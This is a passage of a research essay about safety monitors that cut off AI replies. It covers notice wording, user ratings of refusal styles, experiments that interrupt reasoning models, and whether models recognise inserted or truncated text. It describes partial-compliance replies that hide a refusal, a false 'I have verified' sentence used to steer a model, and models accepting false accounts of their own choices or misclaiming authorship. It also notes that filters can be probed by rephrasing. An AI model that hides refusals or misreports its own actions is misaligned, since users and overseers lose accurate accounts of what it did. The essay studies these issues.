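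DeepSeek doesn't have to follow its American competitors' rules, but they are a useful standard for comparison. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model may decline without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about declining. It should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It must not give a watered-down answer while pretending that this is its best effort, which the constitution describes as a form of dishonesty. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, since revised, OpenAI also asked the model to be explicit when it didn't fully comply with a request. OpenAI considered it misleading to deliberately leave out information that would materially change the user's understanding.

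By these standards, DeepSeek's usual notice is right to show users that the service is withholding an answer, but its wording about scope is at best evasive. Baidu-Chat's shortened answers fail more clearly because they include no explicit notice that text is missing.

Both documents set rules for the model, but the model can't be open about declining once a monitor has ended its reply. It seems reasonable to hold the company to the same standard in that case, since it wrote the rule and runs the monitor. The notice under the fragment then has to make clear that the service has withheld something. A notice that calls the stop the model's decision, as parts of Anthropic's and Google's documentation do, doesn't meet that standard, even if everything else in the notice is true.

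### The case for vague notices

Companies have a good reason not to explain in detail why a filter stopped a reply. If a notice names the phrase or rule behind the stop, people trying to get around the filter can change the phrase and try again until they learn what it catches. For a filter against help with biological weapons, that risk could matter more than the annoyance of a few puzzled researchers. Most stops may also be false alarms, in which case a precise accusation would hurt a user who did nothing wrong.

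But this argument justifies withholding details, not giving a false explanation. "An automatic filter removed this answer" doesn't reveal what triggered the filter or which rule applied. It tells someone who has just watched the answer disappear almost nothing new, except that the model was able to answer. "There was an issue connecting" hides no more from an attacker, who can find out by trying again that the connection works, and users with ordinary questions are the most likely to believe it.

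How much secrecy is justified also depends on what the filter is for. DeepSeek operates under Chinese rules that require services to uphold "core socialist values". A notice mentioning legal restrictions on the subject would tell users that the gap is political, so they could look for the answer elsewhere, and it would not help anyone build a weapon. DeepSeek did not reply when Reporters Without Borders asked about its moderation policies, so its reasons for the wording remain unknown.

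### How people rate different ways of refusing

The field reports record what users saw but not how they judged it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured reactions to different ways of refusing in an experiment where 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies.

Each participant used four chatbots, one for each sensitive area: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, they chose two topics and saw a prepared question on each, one with a harmless motive and the other with a harmful one. For example, "How do vaccines work?" could come from a medical student with an assignment or from someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines ineffective. The chatbots refused only the questions with harmful motives for some participants, and only those with harmless motives for the rest.

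GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, in five styles:

- A direct refusal declined without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gave one.
- A redirection declined but offered something related.
- Partial compliance seemed cooperative but stayed vague, with no practical detail and no mention of a refusal.
- Full compliance answered the question.

Each participant saw every kind of refusal once and four full answers, and rated each reply on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rating for full compliance and, for each other style, a regression coefficient, which is the difference from that average. For frustration and disturbance, a positive coefficient is a worse result.

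| Rating | Full compliance | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
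| Frustration | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

Direct refusals got the worst ratings on every scale, lowering helpfulness from 5.38 to 1.70, close to the bottom of the scale. Giving a reason helped transparency most, more than halving the drop, but explained refusals were still nearly as frustrating as direct ones. Partial compliance worsened ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did on all seven scales.

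The motive made little difference to the ratings overall, although participants playing someone with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing someone with a harmless one. Zheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. This is limited evidence, because the same person gave both ratings about a minute apart.

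They also found that nine language models responded to such questions with partial compliance less often than with other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance last, so training may be steering models away from the kind of refusal people like best.

That may not be a bad thing. Under the instructions for partial compliance, a reply had to hide that it was a refusal, which is very close to what Anthropic's constitution forbids. Yet participants rated these replies about 4.4 out of 7 for transparency, slightly higher than the explained refusals, which openly declined and gave a reason. People can't mark a reply down for an omission they don't notice, so the ratings are good evidence of what they find pleasant but poor evidence of honesty. A company that designed its notices by satisfaction scores alone might end up hiding its refusals.

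These results are weak evidence about cut replies. GPT-4o wrote every partial answer as a complete text that stayed general throughout. When a monitor cuts a reply, the fragment usually has as much detail as the model would normally give up to the stop, and nothing after it. People might prefer the fragment because it contains something they can use, or dislike it because it breaks off just before the part they wanted. The loss of 1.42 points in helpfulness therefore doesn't measure the effect of a cut. The figures for direct refusals are closer to the case where a service erases an answer and shows only a notice, but the participants hadn't watched an answer disappear, which could well make people angrier.

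The questions were also unusually harmless. Few people would accept a refusal to explain how vaccines work, but they might object less to a refusal if the question sounded dangerous. Participants were playing a role, each exchange lasted a single turn, and nobody tested what they understood or believed afterwards.

### Removed posts and half-truths

Research on social media covers a case that the refusal experiment leaves out, in which text is removed after it has appeared. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. In a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed by moderators, Jhaver and other colleagues found that 37% didn't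 understand why their posts were removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

Neither study assigned explanations at random, so communities that explain their decisions may also differ in other ways. Reddit users lose something they wrote themselves and can learn to write differently, whereas someone whose AI answer disappears didn't write it and has little control over the next one. The finding about fairness probably applies to AI answers better than the one about behaviour, because it doesn't depend on whether the user can avoid the next removal.

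For fragments that stay on the screen, the nearest research is on paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, ran a series of experiments, many of them about negotiations. People who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying their words were true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression. A company could make the same defence of a fragment in which every sentence is correct, and its users might still object to the false impression it left.

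Palterers mean to mislead, though, and a company that stops an answer for safety normally doesn't. Users may more easily forgive being misled by accident, especially if the notice makes clear that it was an accident. None of these studies showed people an answer that broke off partway, so they don't show how much a notice would help, or whether people who had already acted on the fragment would care about the company's intentions.

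## Experiments that stop a model in the middle of its reasoning

Nobody in those studies read a cut-off answer, but researchers have often cut off a model's reasoning and measured what the model did next. Reasoning models write notes before an answer to try out approaches and check results, and a special marker separates the notes from the answer. Anyone who runs an open model can cut the notes at any token, add a few words and let the model continue.

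Stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning is the closest controlled test of whether it stays coherent after a cut. The researcher can choose where the cut falls, compare the result with an uncut version and check the answer against a known solution, which isn't the case when a monitor stops a reply.

### Two stages and a cut point

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, split each run into two stages. In the first, the model M receives a question q and writes its notes r. The researchers keep only the first part of the notes, up to the cut point X, and add an interruption i. In the second stage, the model continues from there:

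M(q, r<sub>:X</sub>, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r′ is any further reasoning and a′ is the new answer. If a* is the correct answer, the accuracy at cut point X is

A<sub>i</sub>(X) = Pr[a′ = a* | X, i]

Wu and colleagues cut the notes after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their full length. They used several interruptions:

- A hard stop closes the notes, so the model has to answer. A stricter version also starts the answer in a fixed format.
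- A request to hurry lets the model go on reasoning.
- An update changes the problem.

The main models were Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2. The mathematics tasks came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (a mixed set) and AIME (a hard American competition), and the programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models, because outsiders can't edit those models' reasoning.

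### Later stops usually give better answers

Researchers first forced early answers to find out whether models use their written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer every time. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Cutting the reasoning therefore does little harm when the model could have answered without it.

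In 2025, early stopping became a way to control computing costs. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing. When the model reaches a token limit, software ends its reasoning and can add "Final Answer:" to prompt a reply. To make the model reason longer, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds "Wait". Extending the reasoning this way raised the 2024 AIME score of the paper's model, s1-32B, from 50% to 57%. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) attributes most of the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy to the forced stops, which lower accuracy, rather than to the extra reasoning.

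Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also found that accuracy generally rose as the hard stop came later. The exceptions were Magistral's results on AIME at the 30% cut and on programming tasks, where a late stop gave slightly better results than no stop.

The last part of a model's reasoning often adds little. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the final segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to answer at successive points in its reasoning and found that the answer changed in only 32% of queries.

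More reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on eight sets of questions. After a correct early answer, later attempts from the same reasoning failed between 0.8% and 20.6% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a model can answer differently each time. But when Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers at each of many random stopping points, accuracy still fell more often than chance would explain, by about 1.2 percentage points on average. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B correctly accepted two options, then wrongly dropped one after thinking of a possible exception for trade secrets.

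A correct answer can also rest on reasoning that doesn't support it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score, from 10 to 100, how well the remaining reasoning justified the answer. Among correct answers, those from reasoning stopped early scored lower than those from full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gap was at least 9.8 points. A model's score may not be a reliable measure of justification, but the pattern is very consistent. If a user asked a model stopped early how it reached its answer, it might give an explanation it hadn't worked out before answering.

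### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model whose reasoning is cut off can continue it in the answer meant for the user. When Wu and colleagues imposed early hard stops on AIME and programming tasks, this sometimes made answers ten times as long as usual. They call this reasoning leakage.

In one example, a model had to write a program that finds the roads whose removal would lengthen the shortest route. It started with ordinary code, then wrote pages of comments in which it tried out conditions, rejected them and wrote "I'm stuck again" before settling on one. The comments at least let readers see how uncertain the solution was, while a tidy program with the same mistake would have looked finished.

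Leakage can also make an answer contradict itself. Qwen3-1.7B had to work out Caroline's age, given that Chris is four, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When forced to answer at once, it gave 12, then added a step-by-step explanation that arrived at 24. Software that reads only the first answer would record 12, even though a person who read the whole response would probably believe 24.

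How much reasoning leaks into the answer depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. Nguyen and colleagues looked for words such as "wait" and for thinking markers that reappeared after the stop. They found at least one of these in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's early stops and in almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's. Wu and colleagues measured answer length instead and found leakage in GPT-OSS, though less in the larger version. Their method would detect a model that continues its calculation in the answer without using such words or markers, which Nguyen and colleagues' search would miss.

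Leakage also makes an early stop appear to save more computation than it does. Charts of accuracy against thinking length leave out the reasoning that the model moves into the answer.

### Giving up after a request to hurry

When Wu and colleagues asked models to answer as soon as possible, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less, while Magistral changed little. On easy problems, the faster answers were about as good as the usual ones. On hard problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because the models stopped reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and count a case whenever a model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. They checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with this rule in 90%.

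The panic rates for GPT-OSS-20B show that the timing of the request matters on AIME but much less in programming.

| Share of notes written before the request | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Wu and colleagues estimate that panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors at the 30% cut, and elsewhere they attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to it. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% of cases versus 30.7%), perhaps because it follows instructions to hurry more readily.

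In one failure, GPT-OSS had nearly solved the problem when it was asked to hurry. A player picks four numbers out of ten, and a lottery draws four. The task is to find the chance that all four match, given that at least two do, write it as a fraction m/n, and give m + n. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two of the player's numbers, so the chance is 1/115 and the answer is 116. After the request to hurry, the model wrote that it had everything it needed and repeated the 115 correctly. It then simplified the fraction to 1/105 and answered 106, with no indication that it had rushed.

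### Distrust of new information

For the updates, Wu and colleagues changed each problem, let the model start on the changed version and then sent a correction that restored the original. To check that the models weren't just reciting familiar answers, they also gave them the changed problems without the correction. The models almost never produced the original solutions.

Updates lowered accuracy by up to 60% when they came late. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update at the 30% cut to self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and carries on with the old problem. In one programming task, judges originally gave scores from 0 to y, and the update corrected the range to 1 to y. The model went back and forth between the two versions, although it had been told to expect updates. GPT-OSS rarely had this trouble.

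Doubt can't be the only reason late updates do more harm, because by then the model has based more steps on the old numbers and has no list of which steps those are. The dialogue systems described earlier do keep such a list. More capable models may be better at repairing their work. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tested models that carry out tasks on websites, Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the user's change came late, while smaller models such as Claude Haiku did best when it came early.

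Some doubt is also reasonable, because the update appeared in the middle of the model's own notes, where users don't normally write. A model that believed every such insertion would be easy to manipulate. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) lists preserving appropriate doubt among the goals for training.

### A sentence of explanation, and whose turn it goes in

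After the update, Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and in programming, where Qwen3 remained fragile. The exact words don't seem to matter, since a paraphrase worked about as well.

But the sentence is false, because the model had verified nothing. It accepted the update because its notes now included a claim that it had. A service that used this trick would make the model more accurate by giving it a false account of what it had done.

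Wu and colleagues also tried closing the notes and sending the update as a new message from the user, without the explanation. This worked slightly less well than putting the update in the model's turn with the explanation, especially for Magistral on the two easier mathematics sets, but better than putting it there without the explanation. The second comparison isolates the effect of the turn, because neither update included an explanation. Using the user's turn also requires no false claim. The results are a little uncertain because Qwen3 and Magistral often broke the required format after a new message, and the researchers accepted any correct final result regardless of format.

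In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) built a voice assistant that closes the model's notes, passes on new information as a separate message and lets the model resume. They looked for leakage, panic and self-doubt caused by these interruptions and found none. Separating the new information from the notes more cleanly may not be the only reason these problems were absent, since the tasks were mostly conversations and questions, not competition problems.

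### Training models to cope with interruption

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the chip maker cut the reasoning in some training examples to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens but kept the original answers. Before this training, the model often made up for shortened reasoning by writing longer answers, and after a forced stop it sometimes produced a second closing marker, as if it were still reasoning. Both problems disappeared in NVIDIA's tests after the training. The software in those tests normally waited for the end of a line before stopping the reasoning, which is gentler than cutting at an arbitrary point. That may not explain much, though, because Wu and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-8B when they waited for the end of a paragraph.

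For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA shortened 3% of the reasoning examples in the same way. Wu and colleagues later tested this model and still found leakage and panic, so training on shortened reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model copes with every interruption. The shortened examples prepare a model for a forced stop, which differs from a request to hurry.

Another method rewards the model for the answers it gives when stopped early. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, stopped a small model's notes z at several lengths b<sub>j</sub> and trained it to maximise the average score

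J = E[Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>j</sub> · r(x, z<sub>≤b<sub>j</sub></sub>)]

where x is the question, P<sub>j</sub> is the weight of each length and r is the expected score of the forced answer. With stops at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, the model beat one trained by a standard method at every length they tested. Part of the gain came from other improvements to the training, because a version rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat the standard method throughout.

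Li and Shi trained Qwen3-8B to handle information that arrives while it is thinking. When they based the reward on another model's ratings, the ratings went up, but Qwen3-8B learned to say less aloud and met fewer of the users' requirements. When they rewarded results that software could check, the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 48% to about 73%. Training also gradually weakened useful habits that the reward didn't cover.

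None of these methods rewards a model for telling the user that it had to stop early, which is a concern for honesty. NVIDIA's training examples pair shortened reasoning with answers that came from the full reasoning. A model could learn from them to sound equally sure whether or not it has finished reasoning.

### From a forced answer to a silenced one

These experiments cut the model's reasoning short but still let it answer, whereas a monitor's stop ends the reply. The rates of leaked reasoning and panic don't apply to monitor stops, because both failures occur in what the model writes after the interruption.

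A model that has to answer after half of its notes can still write a complete answer, including the warning about paracetamol, whereas a monitor may let the model finish its notes and then cut the answer before the warning. The accuracy A<sub>i</sub>(X) measures what the model concludes from a fragment, which can be quite different from what a user would conclude. Wu and colleagues also chose their cut points by length, not content, and their tasks either have a single correct solution or require a program that software can test.

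The closest parallel in a deployed service is Anthropic's fallback. The second model doesn't have the first model's notes, so its task is harder than that of the models in these experiments. But it may be able to reason again before it continues, which a hard stop prevents.

Experiments on interrupting voice assistants come closer to cutting off a visible reply. In *EchoChain* (2026), users interrupted spoken replies in 200 conversations, and no model handled more than half of them correctly. A comparison with conversations in which the speakers took turns suggests that many of the failures came from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the task. But here, too, the model got to speak again, and the user had told it something new.

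The results on updates are the most useful for designing notices. Like those updates, a message that a filter stopped the last reply gives the model new information about something it hadn't finished, and the model may doubt or ignore it. If the developer puts the notice in a separate message, the model can tell that it didn't write the notice. Li and Shi do something similar. When a user talks over their assistant, they shorten its last message to the words the user heard and mark it as interrupted. How a model treats an unfinished turn without such a mark needs to be tested separately.

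## Experiments on how a model treats an unfinished or altered earlier turn

After a cut, the model's next reply depends on what the application has kept in the conversation record. Suppose a monitor stops the paracetamol answer after sentence 7, when the model has written the "yes" and the advice on doses but not the exception. The service was still checking sentences 6 and 7, so the user has received only the first five. The user asks, "Why did you stop?"

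### Five ways to store the cut reply

The application can keep the whole fragment, trim it to what the user received, keep it with a note about the cut, replace it with a refusal, or delete the turn. The table shows what the model could truthfully answer in each case.

| Record | What the model has of its earlier reply | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fragment | Seven sentences, ending with the doses | "My answer seems to break off after the doses, and I can't tell why. You also need to check that the cold remedy contains no paracetamol." |
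| Trimmed fragment | The five sentences that the user received | The same, and it matches the user's screen |
| Fragment with a note | The text and "A safety filter stopped this reply" | "A safety filter stopped my answer. I don't know what triggered it, but you still need a warning about cold remedies that contain paracetamol." |
| Refusal instead of the fragment | "Sorry, I can't help with that" | "This conversation contains only a refusal. If you saw something else, I no longer have it." |
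| Deleted turn | Nothing | "I don't have an earlier answer to your question." |

The model can learn why its answer stopped only from the note. Without the note, it can at most infer that the answer is incomplete, and even that is hard here because sentence 7 is a whole sentence and the chat template puts an end marker after it. A model that mistakes the fragment for a finished answer may reply that it didn't stop at all. If the application keeps all seven sentences, the model may also refer to advice that the user never received.

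Storing a refusal is the riskiest choice for honesty, because a model that relies on it will tell the user that it declined to answer, when the user has read a "yes". Deleting the turn, which can result from following Anthropic's advice to discard partial output, at least adds nothing false.

### Whether a model would invent a reason

No published experiment seems to have asked models why they stopped after a monitor had cut their replies, but part of the result can be predicted from how models work. A model draws its answer from the probabilities P(answer | R), where R is the whole record, including the new question. If a monitor's stop and a dropped connection leave the same R, they also leave the same probabilities. In that case, a model that blames a safety filter in 30% of its answers after the monitor's stop will also blame one in 30% of its answers after the dropped connection. The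 fragment may contain a clue to the cause, such as an alarming last word, but the model can still only guess from it.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers gave a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The model wrote nothing down, so every run reached the next step with the same transcript and internal state, and there was no particular choice for a later answer to reveal. When the researchers put a specific secret choice into the transcript, the model assigned that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability. Models can therefore report very reliably what is in the transcript, but a confident report about an earlier moment doesn't prove that what it describes happened.

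Models also sometimes accept a false account of their own behaviour and give reasons for it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to pick the better reply from pairs of AI replies and explain the choice. Wu then calmly told each model that it had picked the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen a reply for its practical focus and called the alternative vague and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised the alternative as focused and clear.

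Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In these tests, the record still contained the model's reasons for its original choice. Wu also ran a version in which the first turn was only a label. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models rejected the false account almost every time in both versions.

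This matters for cut replies because users often assume an explanation in their question, as in "Why did you refuse to answer?" The model can point out that it had started to answer if the fragment is still in the record. If the application has deleted the fragment, the model can't check the user's version, and some models will probably apologise for a refusal they never made. But Wu's models were judging pairs of replies, so the percentages don't apply to this question.

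A model can also take responsibility for text it didn't write. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with unrelated filler. In one case GPT-5.2 told the user that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised. This is a single example that the researchers noticed while checking outputs, but it shows that a model can openly acknowledge a fault and still wrongly attribute it to itself.

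### Whether a model recognises text that it didn't write

A stored refusal is a message that somebody else wrote under the model's name. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such insertions. They wanted questions on which a model has a steady preference but no strong principles, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 candidate questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and added a few back. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

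The researchers then altered the model's turn in one of three ways:

- They wrote the beginning of its reasoning, broke off in the middle of a sentence and let the model continue.
- They wrote roughly the first 25 words of its answer, also broken off in the middle of a sentence.
- They made up a complete earlier reply, then had the user ask for one final answer.

The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. To test detection, they asked the model afterwards whether it had written all of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To test resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position had moved away from the inserted one and back towards its usual preference.

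When the inserted text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, least often when the researchers had made up a whole earlier reply. It never denied writing text that it had written. The table shows that Opus 4.5 often had one of the two abilities without the other.

| Inserted text | Detected it but went along with it | Returned to its usual answer without detecting it |
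|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Whole earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

The 35% figure probably overstates how well the model detects inserted reasoning. The researchers had to put that reasoning in the visible answer, inside thinking tags that Opus 4.5 rarely writes for a casual question. When they let the model explain its verdicts, 97% of the explanations for detected reasoning mentioned a formatting oddity like this. For a made-up earlier reply, the model mostly cited an unfamiliar voice or a contradiction with its later answer. A standard refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" has little distinctive voice, so models may find it harder to tell that they didn't write it than they would with a chatty paragraph about video games.

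The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts a model detects and the share of its own texts it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. For made-up earlier replies that opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 rose from close to 50% to about 70% when it could reason first or received an explanation of how such insertions work. Its accuracy fell when the researchers simply asked whether it had written every word of its earlier turns, which is closer to how a user would ask.

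When Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer after a made-up earlier reply, it didn't acknowledge the earlier position in 53% of cases and openly corrected it in 22%. In one example, the made-up reply named upbeat pop as the model's preferred background music, and the model then chose lo-fi beats without acknowledging the earlier answer. A user who remembered that answer would find this incoherent, even though the model was stating its own preference.

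### Why a cut fragment is a different case

A cut fragment contains only the model's own words, so there is no one else's writing to detect. The more relevant figure is how often models wrongly disown their own text. In the preference test, most models did so in few or no cases, and the highest rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash in the reasoning condition. But no monitor had cut off that text, and a cut can leave missing spaces or other damage, which Opus 4.5 sometimes cited as evidence of tampering.

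Models may also be less willing to claim work that went badly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave models records of attempts to fix real software problems and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful attempts more readily than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the record, even for most of its own successes. A reply that ends without its conclusion looks somewhat like a failed attempt, so some models might deny having written it. The denial would be false, although the model could truthfully say that it hadn't chosen where the reply ended.

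In one set of records, the testing software had inserted invisible tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign of who wrote the messages, and removing them substantially changed its answers. An application that marks an interrupted reply with an unusual code might lead a model to conclude that someone else wrote the whole message, so a plain sentence saying that the reply was interrupted would be safer.

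When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) warned Opus 4.5 that its turns might contain foreign text, its detection of such text rose by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the warning also raised the share of cases in which the model moved away from a genuine earlier reply, from 1% to 12%. A note about a cut should therefore make clear that the model wrote the words but didn't choose where they ended.

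In a further test with 2,772 items, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in an existing conversation and asked models to continue. The models almost never commented on the replacement unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Several of the models had performed well above chance when the researchers asked them directly about authorship.

### What the ending might reveal

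Models also react to their own text in ways that they don't put into words. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. This quantity, called entropy, is

H = −Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>v</sub> log p<sub>v</sub>

where p<sub>v</sub> is the probability of token v. It is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. The researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without the training that turns a model into an assistant didn't show it.

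Surprise explains part of this. If a token had probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy of the next step changed roughly in proportion to how much more surprising the token was than expected:

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Here a measures the model's sensitivity to surprise, and β is the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as expected. A model usually assigns high probability to its own words, so its entropy stays low.

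This suggests that every word in a stored fragment will be familiar to the model and only the end marker will be out of place. If the model was about to write sentence 8, it would have given a very low probability to ending its turn after sentence 7, so the marker that the template adds could work as an internal signal that the ending is wrong. This is speculation, since the researchers added tokens that the model might have written next, and the formula may not hold for a marker in such an unlikely place. If the monitor cuts the answer where it could naturally have ended, there will be little surprise for the model to notice.

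A model seems to use another method to judge whether its text is its own. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and describe it, then to report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and the researchers replaced those for the user's request with the results from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that somebody else had written the beginning, although it had chosen the food freely. The replacement had the same effect in all eight subjects they tried, including sports and inventions.

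The swap also worked in reverse. When the researchers had actually written the beginning of an answer about haggis, the swap made that text fit the request, and the model stopped reporting it. The probability of a report fell below 1% in four of the five subjects tested. The model apparently compares the text with a plan that it can recover from the user's request. It does this only when someone asks, and the representation of surprise plays no part.

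*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) had reported a similar result in Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's turn and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for that word to the model's processing of the text before the word, the model tended to accept it as intentional. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on whether its earlier internal state contained something like an intention, even an artificial one.

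Both experiments suggest that a model will accept the words of a fragment because they fit its plan. They don't test whether it can tell that its plan went beyond the text. Researchers could test this by cutting off a model's own replies at random points, adding the usual marker and asking whether the model had meant to stop there, with complete replies for comparison. The application would have to keep the earlier record unchanged, since the model rebuilds its plan from that text. Even then, the model could only produce a likely continuation, not recall the one the monitor prevented.

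A fallback model continues a fragment that another model wrote, and in later turns a model may read a reply that two models wrote. The experiments with inserted text apply better to these cases than to a conversation with a single model.

### Keeping the fragment or deleting it

Whether deleting a turn does harm depends on how much the next reply builds on it. Huang and colleagues tested this with real chatbot conversations. They had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the later messages with different versions of the conversation history, and used GPT-5 to compare each answer with one based on the full history.

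| What the model received | Result compared with the full record |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the latest exchange before the new message | Often as good |
| User's messages, with "[Response provided]" for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Only the new message | Much worse |

So little was lost partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation, and partly because earlier replies can make later ones worse. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and a model that checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies found it in about 14% of them. In one conversation, a user had received code for a method of displaying complex data and then asked for a different method. The new code was correct when the old reply was left out of the record, but when it was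 included, the new code kept a setting from the first method, which caused an error.

This finding supports deleting a false or dangerous fragment, but it is a weaker argument for deleting an incomplete one, because the user's next message after a cut is unlikely to be typical. Users will often write "go on" or ask what happened, and these requests make no sense without the fragment. The study also found that keeping only the latest exchange was often enough, but after a cut, that is the exchange the application would delete.

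A summary might be a good compromise. It could state that the reply said yes, gave doses and broke off before it was complete. That would leave out the details that a later answer might copy, but still let the model answer "Why did you stop?" without guessing. However, Huang and colleagues summarised only complete replies, and a model that summarises a fragment could easily turn it into a finished answer, so a program would have to add that the reply was incomplete.

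If a cut-off reply stays in the conversation, who it is attributed to can affect how the model treats it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when it could see that answer. The tendency largely disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. A "yes" in the model's own fragment may therefore influence the next reply more than the same "yes" in a quotation. That helps if the answer was right and only unfinished, but if it was wrong, the model could defend an answer that it might have corrected if it had finished.

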